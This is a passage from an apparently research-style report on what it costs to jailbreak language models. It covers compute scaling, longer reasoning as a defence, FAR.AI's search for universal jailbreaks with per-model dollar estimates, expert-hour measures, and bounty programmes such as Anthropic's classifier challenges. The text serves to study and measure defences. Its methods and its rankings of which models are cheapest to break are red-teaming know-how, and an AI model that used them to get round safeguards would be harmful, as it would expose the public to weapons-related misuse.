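Further training can even reduce the compute needed to attack a model. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested successive versions of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. The template attack took 9 trillion FLOP before any training in how to respond to users, 52 trillion after the first stage of that training and 26 trillion after the last. They also tested a version of Qwen3-4B that its developers had given extra safety training on harmful requests in ordinary language. It resisted rewritten prompts better, but GCG's success rate rose from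 36% to 67%. A model's resistance therefore depends on which attacks its developer trains against, as well as on how much compute the training uses.

### Giving the model more time to reason

A developer can also spend compute when the model is used, by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. In one set of tests, the model had to do arithmetic despite text planted in the prompt to trick it into a particular wrong answer. In another, it had to answer questions from web pages that contained planted instructions. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for an attack of a given strength, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for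 longer.

Tests with human attackers showed a smaller gain for the defender. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with no clear trend across the three levels in between. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked against the lowest and 19% against the highest. A program that can send thousands of prompts can easily make twice as many attempts, though this would be inconvenient for someone typing by hand.

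Zaremba and colleagues also describe three exceptions:

- **Ambiguous rules.** When an automated attacker reworded requests for help with misuse, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Many of the requests were for information with both harmful and legitimate uses, and the attacker often found a wording that the model's policy arguably allowed. More reasoning helps a model apply a rule but can't settle what an unclear rule should say.
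- **Cutting the reasoning short.** Some prompts got the model to reason less, which made it easier to fool. This worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A provider can watch for answers that took unusually little compute.
- **Wasted reasoning.** Sometimes the model got stuck in a long, unproductive chain of thought. Attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical ones, at all but the lowest setting.

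Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on 12 open-weight reasoning models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*. One of them, QwQ-32B, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Extra reasoning made little difference to how often the models refused harmful requests, which matters most for misuse. If the attacker could read the reasoning, more of it made the models less robust, because a longer text has more chances to contain something harmful. When harmful material in the reasoning counted as a failure, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning grew. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning, but many providers of hosted models hide it.

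Later tests have not settled how much reasoning helps. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) found that reasoning made one model substantially harder to jailbreak over several turns of conversation, and found no systematic link between robustness and model size. *Safety Paradox* (2026) tested a different attack and found inconsistent protection across newer models, some of which did worse with more reasoning. Reasoning also depends on accurate input. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), reasoning did not help a Claude model classify altered images when the model relied on descriptions from a second model that the alterations had fooled.

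### The capability gap

More compute also produces more capable models, which are better at jailbreaking other models and harder to jailbreak themselves. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings in which one language model tried to jailbreak another. The researchers first removed the attacking models' safeguards, since a model with safeguards often refuses to attack. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

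The researchers used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, to measure capability. They defined the capability gap *δ* as the logit of the attacker's score minus the logit of the target's, this time with natural logarithms. The logit of the attack success rate then followed a straight line:

logit(success rate) = *k* × *δ* + *b*

For the median target, *k* was 1.73 and *b* was −0.79. When the attacker and target have equal scores, *δ* is zero and the line predicts a 31% success rate. Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human red-teamer would score 89.8%. At that score, the predicted success rate is 64% against a model that scores 80% and 11% against one that scores 95%.

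If this pattern holds, people working unaided will find new models harder and harder to jailbreak. But they can use an open-weight model as the attacker once someone has removed its safeguards, so a model that stays in service for a long time faces stronger attackers with each open-weight release.

Heavy safety training can make a model resist attacks much better than its test scores predict. This happened with four early Llama models from Meta, though some of them also refused harmless requests, and later Llama models returned to the general trend. The forecast for human attackers is less certain than the measurements because it is based on four automated methods, which don't capture a skilled person's ability to apply a trick learned on one request to the next. Stronger methods also shifted the curve, letting attackers succeed across a wider gap.

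### FLOP, money and permitted queries

An attack's success rate means little without the attacker's budget, and the number of attempts is only part of that budget. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that two attacks that collect the same number of answers can use very different amounts of compute. Risk-compute curves therefore count all the FLOP an attack uses, including those of any helper model.

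*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) objects to budgeting attacks on hosted models in FLOP, because outsiders can't measure the FLOP a closed model uses and the same total may involve a handful of queries to the target or hundreds. Providers limit how fast a user can send queries and may suspend an account that sends suspicious ones, so the paper gives every attack the same number of queries to the target and counts calls to the attacker's own model separately.

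Which attack works better can depend on the number of queries allowed. Against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a search guided by a second language model succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five queries, compared with 43.5% for random variations of the prompt. Within 100 queries, the random method did better, succeeding on 96.0% of requests compared with 91.5%. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each query carries a 1% chance of losing the account. An attacker then has a 95% chance of keeping the account through five queries but only a 37% chance of keeping it through 100. The price of so few queries hardly matters, and the guided search is the better choice even though it uses extra compute on the attacker's side.

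Nobody limits how many queries an attacker can run on an open-weight model, so the only limit is the compute they can pay for, whereas an attacker using a stolen API key is limited only by the number of queries.

An attacker can hide some of the work from the provider by preparing an attack on an open-weight model and then trying it on the hosted one. Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this by developing GCG strings on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and using them against a different 8-billion-parameter model. The strings worked on 15% of requests. Success rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so more compute on the small model added little. Private compute can replace some queries to the real target, but it could not replace all of them in this test.

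### Why cryptography is different

Cryptographers have long measured security by the work an attacker must do, and they can increase that work enormously with little extra work for the user. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into the two primes that produce it. The key size is the length of that number in bits. The public factoring record had stood at 829 bits since 2020 and was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, set the second record by factoring an 896-bit number with the help of Claude, and he published the two factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026).

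*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. A GPU-year is one graphics processor working for a year, so about 1,100 chips would have to run for all ten days. Weis used idle machines, but renting H100s for the same number of GPU-hours at October's list price would cost about $1 million.

Many systems now use 2,048-bit keys. The website *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring one would be about 35 billion times as hard as factoring RSA-896 by the same method, or roughly a trillion GPU-years. If Weis's chips were about as fast as an H100, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 would need more than 50,000 years to factor one key. By the same kind of estimate, a 1,024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896, so around that size, every 26 extra bits double the attacker's work.

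Lengthening an RSA key adds far more work for the attacker than for the user. With simple arithmetic, the work of decrypting grows as the cube of the key's length, so going from 896 to 2,048 bits multiplies the user's work by about 12. It multiplies the attacker's work by 35 billion. On the kind of plot that Howe and colleagues drew, that is an average slope of nearly 10, while their language models all had slopes below 1.

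Better methods can still make a key of fixed size easier to break. Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, an engineering speedup rather than a mathematical breakthrough. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents working with cryptographers also found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys and cut the cost of forging signatures made with them. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against these attacks, so users of shorter keys can protect themselves by switching.

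Developers of language models have no setting like the length of an encryption key, which they could increase to make attacks much harder. An RSA key only has to keep out people who lack one secret, whereas a deployed model has to help a toxicologist and refuse a poisoner who may ask almost the same question. In OpenAI's tests, longer reasoning came closest to such a setting. It pushed the success rates of many attacks towards zero, but only when the model had a clear rule to apply.

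## What does it cost to jailbreak a hosted model?

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that in July 2026, an attacker with the right tools could have found a reliable way past the safeguards of Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI's flagship model, for $100 to $200 in queries, at least outside biology. The leaderboard's search found nothing that worked on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also covered Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The UK's AI Security Institute instead counts the hours its specialists need to find a jailbreak.

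### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues started with 67 jailbreak techniques, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more. The team tried all 1,500 on each model in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

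Each domain had 72 harmful requests. Half, which outside experts reviewed, asked for technical details with little or no legitimate use. The other half were simpler questions with an obvious harmful purpose. Testing every combination on every request would have taken more than two million queries, so the researchers dropped failing combinations early. They first tested each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four, they tested it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on at least half of those, on the full set of 72. A combination that reached the 75% threshold on the full set counted as a universal jailbreak.

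| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Average cost of each one found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The red-teamer's choices worked 12 times as often as random ones on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the red-teamer had not tuned them to either model. Both the red-teamer's choices and the random ones worked best in the same domains, so experience seems to have reduced the number of attempts needed without uncovering a different kind of weakness. Some requests needed no jailbreak. When the researchers simply repeated each request ten times, Grok 4.5 answered 7 of the 36 technical requests about radiological and nuclear weapons at least once.

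Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Filters probably explain much of this. When the researchers sent biology requests without a jailbreak, every provider blocked at least 80% of them before the model began to answer. The providers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked none of the explosives or hacking requests this way.

The result for biology is less certain than it looks, because an AI grader decided which answers counted as successes. When the researchers checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the grader had missed a third of the successful ones in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a technique that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the threshold. The misses were probably uneven, because the grader also missed 27% of successful answers in explosives, and some techniques still passed there. Ten of the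 red-teamer's choices had also passed in biology on the previous version, Grok 4.3, though none did on Grok 4.5. The grader counted only 2.3% of failed answers as successes.

The security company F5 also ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last when it added the two models to its own list, according to its *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026).

### From a count to a price

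The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the cost of the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, so the whole search cost about $3,700. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak can stop at the first. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost to someone who tries combinations in random order, gives each a cheap first test and confirms only the promising ones:

expected cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (1 / *w*) × *r*

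Here *c* is the average price of a query, based on the tokens it uses and the provider's prices. The attacker first tests every candidate on eight requests, and a share *s* pass by working on at least four. The attacker then tests those on 103 requests in total, so the square brackets hold the average number of queries per candidate. A standard sample-size calculation gives 103 as the smallest number of requests for which the test would wrongly accept a candidate with a true success rate of 75% only about 5% of the time, but would accept one with a rate of 85% about 80% of the time.

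The share of candidates that pass both tests is *w*, so the attacker has to try 1/*w* candidates on average to find one that does. Timm and colleagues give less weight to candidates with middling success rates when they calculate *w*. Finally, *r* corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the working candidates have no distinctive building blocks in common, and it rises as they share more of them.

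To see how this works, suppose that a query costs 5 cents, 10% of candidates pass the first test, 2% pass both and *r* is 2. These are made-up numbers. Then:

- Each candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries, which cost about 88 cents.
- The attacker expects to try 50 × 2 = 100 candidates.
- The total is 1,750 queries, at a cost of about $88.

The correction for near-duplicates is debatable. If an attacker draws at random from this pool, the number of attempts before the first success depends on how many candidates work, even if they are nearly identical. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different set of ideas, which might not include the one trick behind all the successes.

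The table gives the estimates for each domain, with and without the cheap first test.

| Model and method | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with first test | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, without | $719 | over $14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with first test | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
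| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without | $3,300 | over $14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, either way | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

An attacker who skips the first test pays roughly five to eleven times as much for the same result.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, uses the simpler averages, which can mislead. They make hacking Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. In the corrected estimates, hacking is the most expensive of the four domains where the search succeeded, possibly because many of the hacking jailbreaks were variations on one idea. In the full report, $58 is the average cost of an attack that works in at least one domain. The announcement describes it as enough for an attack that worked in every domain, although none of the random combinations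 reached the threshold in biology.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts. Timm and colleagues recalculated the costs under many settings, and Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini's median cost across the five domains ranged from $285 to $3,300 when only the length of the first test changed.

### How a failed search gives a lower bound

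Even if a few of the possible combinations work on a model, 1,000 random draws might miss them. If three in every 1,000 combinations work, the chance that all 1,000 draws fail is 0.997<sup>1000</sup>, or about 5%, and it is lower if more combinations work. When all 1,000 draws fail, Timm and colleagues can therefore be 95% confident that no more than three in 1,000 combinations work, so a random search would have to test at least 333 candidates on average. They multiply this number by the cost of testing each candidate to get the floor of about $14,200.

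The floor applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If three in 1,000 combinations worked, someone who tried only 100 would have a 26% chance of finding one. The floor is also the same $14,200 for every model on which the search found nothing, so it can't be used to tell which of them is strongest. It covers only random draws from this pool of techniques, and an attacker with a better idea might need far fewer queries.

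### What the price leaves out

The formula counts only the cost of queries. It leaves out the cost of having specialists build FAR.AI's toolkit and the cost of accounts that the provider closes. In the made-up example, the attacker sends 1,750 dangerous requests before finding one jailbreak, which gives the provider many chances to notice. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without their tools, the figures show which models are harder to break but aren't actual prices.

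They also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running these on so many combinations would have cost too much. Such attacks can be especially effective against well-defended models. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single prompts with attacks over several turns of conversation on 15 hosted models. With more turns, the success rate rises from 2% to 11% against Claude Opus 4.5 and from 3% to 25% against GPT-5.4. It falls against three Amazon models, so a longer conversation doesn't always help the attacker.

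No one checked whether the answers were correct, either. The grader looked for specific, relevant and usable content, which can still be wrong. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

A jailbreak's price also doesn't measure how much harm the jailbreak makes possible. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a separate rating for that harm, based on the capabilities a jailbreak adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy.

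### Expert hours

The UK's AI Security Institute measures skilled labour, which FAR.AI's formula omits. Its testers try to find a universal jailbreak for each system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to get help with biological misuse from the first, using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well.

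Seven hours of work is still cheap. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the labour cost rose from about $17 to $700. But few people have the skill to do it, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. It also cautions that its measure of success doesn't show whether a novice could use the model's answers.

The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the subject of the request. Xander Davies, a researcher at the institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Some safeguards cover only one kind of request, and a developer can block a subject more strictly if few people have a legitimate reason to ask about it.

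The institute attributes most of the differences between systems to how much effort developers put into defences. In data from a public contest, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. Panfilov and colleagues, however, found that more capable models were harder to jailbreak. Their attackers were language models, while those in the contest were people, which may partly explain the disagreement.

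Specialists at the institute developed a universal jailbreak for hacking requests on GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. FAR.AI later tried its fixed list of attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak, perhaps because the update had worked or because its attacks were weaker.

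The institute later found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of tests on GPT-5.6 before its launch, some within hours. The security company Penligent reports this, citing OpenAI's documentation of the model. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so passing that test is weak evidence that a model can resist a specialist.

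### Success rates in November 2026

OpenAI and Google have released newer models since FAR.AI's tests. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, tests new models with attacks from those contests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. The table adds the average number of attempts per success, which is one divided by that chance.

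| Model | Chemical success rate | Attempts per success | Biological success rate | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 71 | 2.9% | 34 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 43 | 3.3% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 18 | 6.2% | 16 |

One success is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices. The rates also come from practised attackers, and a beginner would probably do worse. Biology safeguards were slightly easier to break than chemistry safeguards on all three models, whereas in FAR.AI's random search, biology was the only domain where the safeguards held on every model. The two organisations used different requests and different attacks, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

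Gray Swan's contest in the second half of November shows that jailbreaking skill varies widely. Over 12 days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 people, about one in four, broke any model, and they averaged 133 successes each. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, though some of those who broke no model may have given up after a few.

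### The scarce resource

All of these attackers had enough money for queries. Against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a good collection of techniques was harder to get than the money, because anyone with FAR.AI's toolkit could afford to search for a combination that worked. Experience made the search much shorter. On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations worked, compared with three in four of those the red-teamer chose.

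FAR.AI had no technique that worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and spending another $14,200 on random search might not have found one. The institute had a few specialists who could develop new techniques for GPT-5.6, so it was limited by their time. Most participants in Gray Swan's contest could make plenty of attempts but lacked the specialists' skill.

Automation can reduce the labour needed for each new attack. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, describes an automated attack that cost only a few hundred dollars in queries. However, the attack took months of expert work to develop, and it ran on accounts exempt from bans.

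## What do bug bounties and jailbreak communities show about attackers with little compute?

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws. When an AI developer offers one for jailbreaks, it comes close to running an experiment on attackers who have time and skill but little compute. Anthropic has published the most detailed results, from tests it ran with HackerOne, a company that manages bounty programmes. In February 2025, Anthropic paid outsiders $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work, roughly $15 an hour, and learned of one universal jailbreak.

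### Two tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers filter requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to the first test, based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement. They ranged from university professors and paid red-teamers to newcomers. The goal was to find one jailbreak that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about such weapons, and a single report could earn up to $15,000. The paper on the test, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), counts 183 people as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

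None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine got answers to more than six questions at that standard. When the researchers required full detail, no report got answers to more than five.

Anthropic's announcement of the same name (2025) puts the effort at more than 3,000 hours over two months. The paper's central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the announcement's figure is close to the bottom of that range. The researchers based their estimate on usage logs, calibrated against the hours participants reported. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, mostly for partial successes, which is about $20 an hour at the central estimate.

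The prototype was strong partly because its settings were so strict that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. But the scores probably overstate what the participants achieved. The most successful ones mainly exploited the automated grader, for example with long answers that earned points through their length. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a programming error, which let through up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged an answer.

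Partial success is also less useful to someone whose project has many steps. The paper assumes, based on its most successful participant, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers about all the steps in a ten-step process is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%.

The second test was a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak. Another's method was borderline universal because it involved feeding the model parts of one answer, and the other two used several jailbreaks each, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic added cash prizes on the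 third day, which may have drawn in stronger participants, but the extra days alone may have been enough.

Anthropic reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Its chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count may leave out people who didn't pass it.

At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for a specialist, the 3,700 hours would have cost $370,000, nearly seven times what Anthropic paid. The compute would have cost far less than the labour. 300,000 long prompts would cost $480 at Together AI's price for Qwen3-235B, or $24,000 if a leading model cost 50 times as much.

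However, the $370,000 covers everyone's search, including the hundreds of people who failed. The two members of the winning team could have worked at most 336 hours in the week, which would have cost $33,600 at $100 an hour. A sponsor who knew to hire them could therefore have saved over 90% of the total.

### Later rewards and results

In May, Anthropic (2025) offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved them to Claude Opus 4. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report results for four successive versions of the safeguard in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first two versions protected those models. Participants again faced eight questions. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got at least half the normal detail on more than five questions, and a universal jailbreak is one that did so on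 all eight.

| Version of the safeguard | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Time a finder needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for a universal jailbreak |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal jailbreak |
| Cheap check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for a high-risk vulnerability |
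| The same, using signals from inside the model | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the high-risk vulnerability |

At $100 an hour, finding the universal jailbreaks took about $2,700 and $10,000 worth of labour. Both amounts fit within the $10,000 budget of RAND's OC2 tier for a lone professional. Neither includes the time of everyone who searched and found nothing.

The absence of universal jailbreaks in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. At the first version's rate per query, 198,000 queries would have produced 1.1 of them on average, with about a 32% chance of producing none. The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is slightly stronger evidence, because the chance of finding one or none at the first version's rate would have been about 12%. Both calculations are rough because they treat queries as independent.

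Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this last version without finding a universal jailbreak. If they would find such jailbreaks at a steady average rate, this implies, with 95% confidence, that each one takes an average of at least 580 collective hours, or $58,000 at the professional rate. The public challenge took 3,700 collective hours to produce one, on an older system and with different questions.

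A bounty can also miss jailbreaks that other people can find. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but Cunningham and colleagues say that experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

More recent programmes have published much less. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology from $25,000 to $50,000, for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It also made the bounty an ongoing private programme, whose members must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement includes no results from the earlier round, so outsiders can't tell whether $25,000 was too low to attract a winner.

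Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks related to hacking when it restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July 2026. It knew of no universal jailbreak for the model the day before, and promised that a team would monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It announced no reward amounts or results at launch.

The largest prize fund belongs to Gray Swan's public platform, the Arena. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes a $300,000 contest with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, which was just starting when Kahn wrote about it in October. Entrants attack AI agents, which are models that browse the web and carry out tasks, by hiding instructions in material the agents will read. The victim of such an attack is usually the agent's own user, so the contest is a poor guide to how hard it is for a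 user to get forbidden help from a model.

### What a reward can and cannot reveal

When someone claims a reward, it was large enough for that person. An unclaimed reward is harder to interpret, since it can go unclaimed for months simply because few people think it is worth their time. Suppose a professional who values their time at $100 an hour thinks they have a 10% chance of winning $25,000. The attempt is worth $2,500 to them on average, so they should give up after 25 hours. That is slightly less than the average time people needed to find a universal jailbreak in the first version of the safeguard that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

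Many participants evidently had reasons other than money. The $55,000 from the public challenge would have come to $162 each if shared equally, and nearly everyone received nothing. Hiring contractors for the same hours would cost a company much more.

The conditions of a bounty can make an attack look easier than it would be in practice:

- **Instant feedback.** In the public challenge, an automated grader told participants whether an answer contained enough detail. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they work.
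- **No bans or repairs.** Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge. Ordinarily it could investigate people who keep setting them off. The most recent test took 198,000 attempts to produce one high-risk vulnerability. If a provider closed an account after every 1,000 such attempts, the search would use up 198 accounts.
- **Inside knowledge.** In the first test, Anthropic described the safeguard's design to participants and let them revise a failed report after feedback.

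Other conditions can make an attack look harder than it is. Anthropic screened the first group for ethical judgement, which excludes the people a developer most wants to know about. Participants also had little reason to improve an attack after being paid. In the first test, they earned the reward as soon as an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, and *Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that stronger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks. Someone who can sell a jailbreak to criminals for more than the reward has a financial reason not to report it, so the developer may never learn of it.

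Non-disclosure agreements keep others from copying a working jailbreak, but they also mean that the public sees only the results the developer chooses to release. A statement that nobody won means little without the number of participants and the hours they spent.

### Who tries to jailbreak models

Jailbreak attempts are common among ordinary users. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed people who use chatbots, and about one in four said they had tried to jailbreak one (228 people, from a sample of about 900 implied by the paper's percentages). They were almost equally likely to cite entertainment, curiosity about the system's limits, and a wish for specific information as motives. Women made up 26% of those who tried but 42% of the whole sample. Those who tried were also slightly younger than other users and rated their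 own knowledge of chatbots more highly.

The survey recorded attempts, so it can't show how many worked or how dangerous the requests were. Still, it suggests that a popular model will face a very large number of amateur attackers, most of whom don't plan to hurt anyone. If a quarter of a service's 100 million users tried once, the provider would have to find any dangerous attackers among 25 million people.

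Many of these people start from existing jailbreaks. In a user study, *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 41 of the 43 participants in the "expert" groups imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree, often reusing the same keywords. Some participants asked ChatGPT itself for ideas, and those prompts worked about as well as others of the same type. Models were much easier to fool at the time, but the study shows how a beginner can jailbreak a model without inventing anything.

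Finding new attacks on the best models now takes more skill. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in the first Arena contest, in September 2024, skilled red-teamers could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. Since then, developers have strengthened their models, and the contests have moved on to agents, which are more complicated to attack. Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, although about 15,000 still belong to the Arena's Discord server.

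Fredrikson does not think jailbreaking takes a technical education, and he believes an undergraduate in any subject could become fairly competent without years of experience. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. This makes skill hard to predict from a person's job or budget. It also makes RAND's lowest tiers seem a less reliable description of jailbreakers, since one person with a few free evenings may be unusually good at it.

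### How jailbreaks spread and how long they last

*Do Anything Now* (2023), the main study of how jailbreak prompts are shared, grouped similar prompts from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and traced where each group first appeared. Most groups began on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One early group appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and about a month later variants had spread to other forums or Discord servers.

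Some groups spread much more slowly. One took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers suspected from the comments on Discord that users there had held it back on purpose. People who want a jailbreak to keep working have good reason to do this, because developers can read public forums. Anthropic has invited reports of universal jailbreaks that people see on social media and forums.

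From September 2023, more of the prompts appeared on websites that offered a jailbreak and a model together as a service. Customers of these sites don't have to understand the jailbreak or even copy it.

A jailbreak written for one model can still work on later ones. The bounty programme 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks and tries its whole catalogue on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 jailbreaks from the catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. If every jailbreak that worked on a later model had also worked on the one before it, 70% of those that worked on Opus 4.7 still worked on Opus 4.8, and 12% of those that worked on Opus 4.8 still worked on Fable 5.

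The count of 11 may be too low, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN finished. But Hall does not say how large the catalogue is or describe what the 11 jailbreaks unlocked, and 0DIN sells a tool that scans for such weaknesses. Anthropic regarded every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

### A disputed claim about Fable 5

Public claims of a jailbreak are often hard to check. In June 2026 Pliny the Liberator posted several screenshots of answers from Fable 5, along with its supposed system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny credited a method that used several AI agents. The article reported no independent test of the method.

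Anthropic examined the examples and told SecurityWeek that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5. This is plausible, because the system routes sensitive requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. The company said the other answers contained only general information that was already public. It also argued that Pliny had exploited a familiar weakness of language models by prompting the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had bypassed those classifiers.

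Both sides had something to gain, since Pliny's reputation rests on breaking new models and Anthropic was selling this one. Screenshots can show that a model gave a surprising answer, but an outsider needs the method and a set of hard questions to confirm that a jailbreak is universal. Publishing the method would settle the argument but also give everyone the jailbreak. Hall blames Pliny's posts for the government order that led to Fable 5's suspension, but Anthropic traces the order to the separate report by Amazon's researchers.

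### What publication does to the cost of an attack

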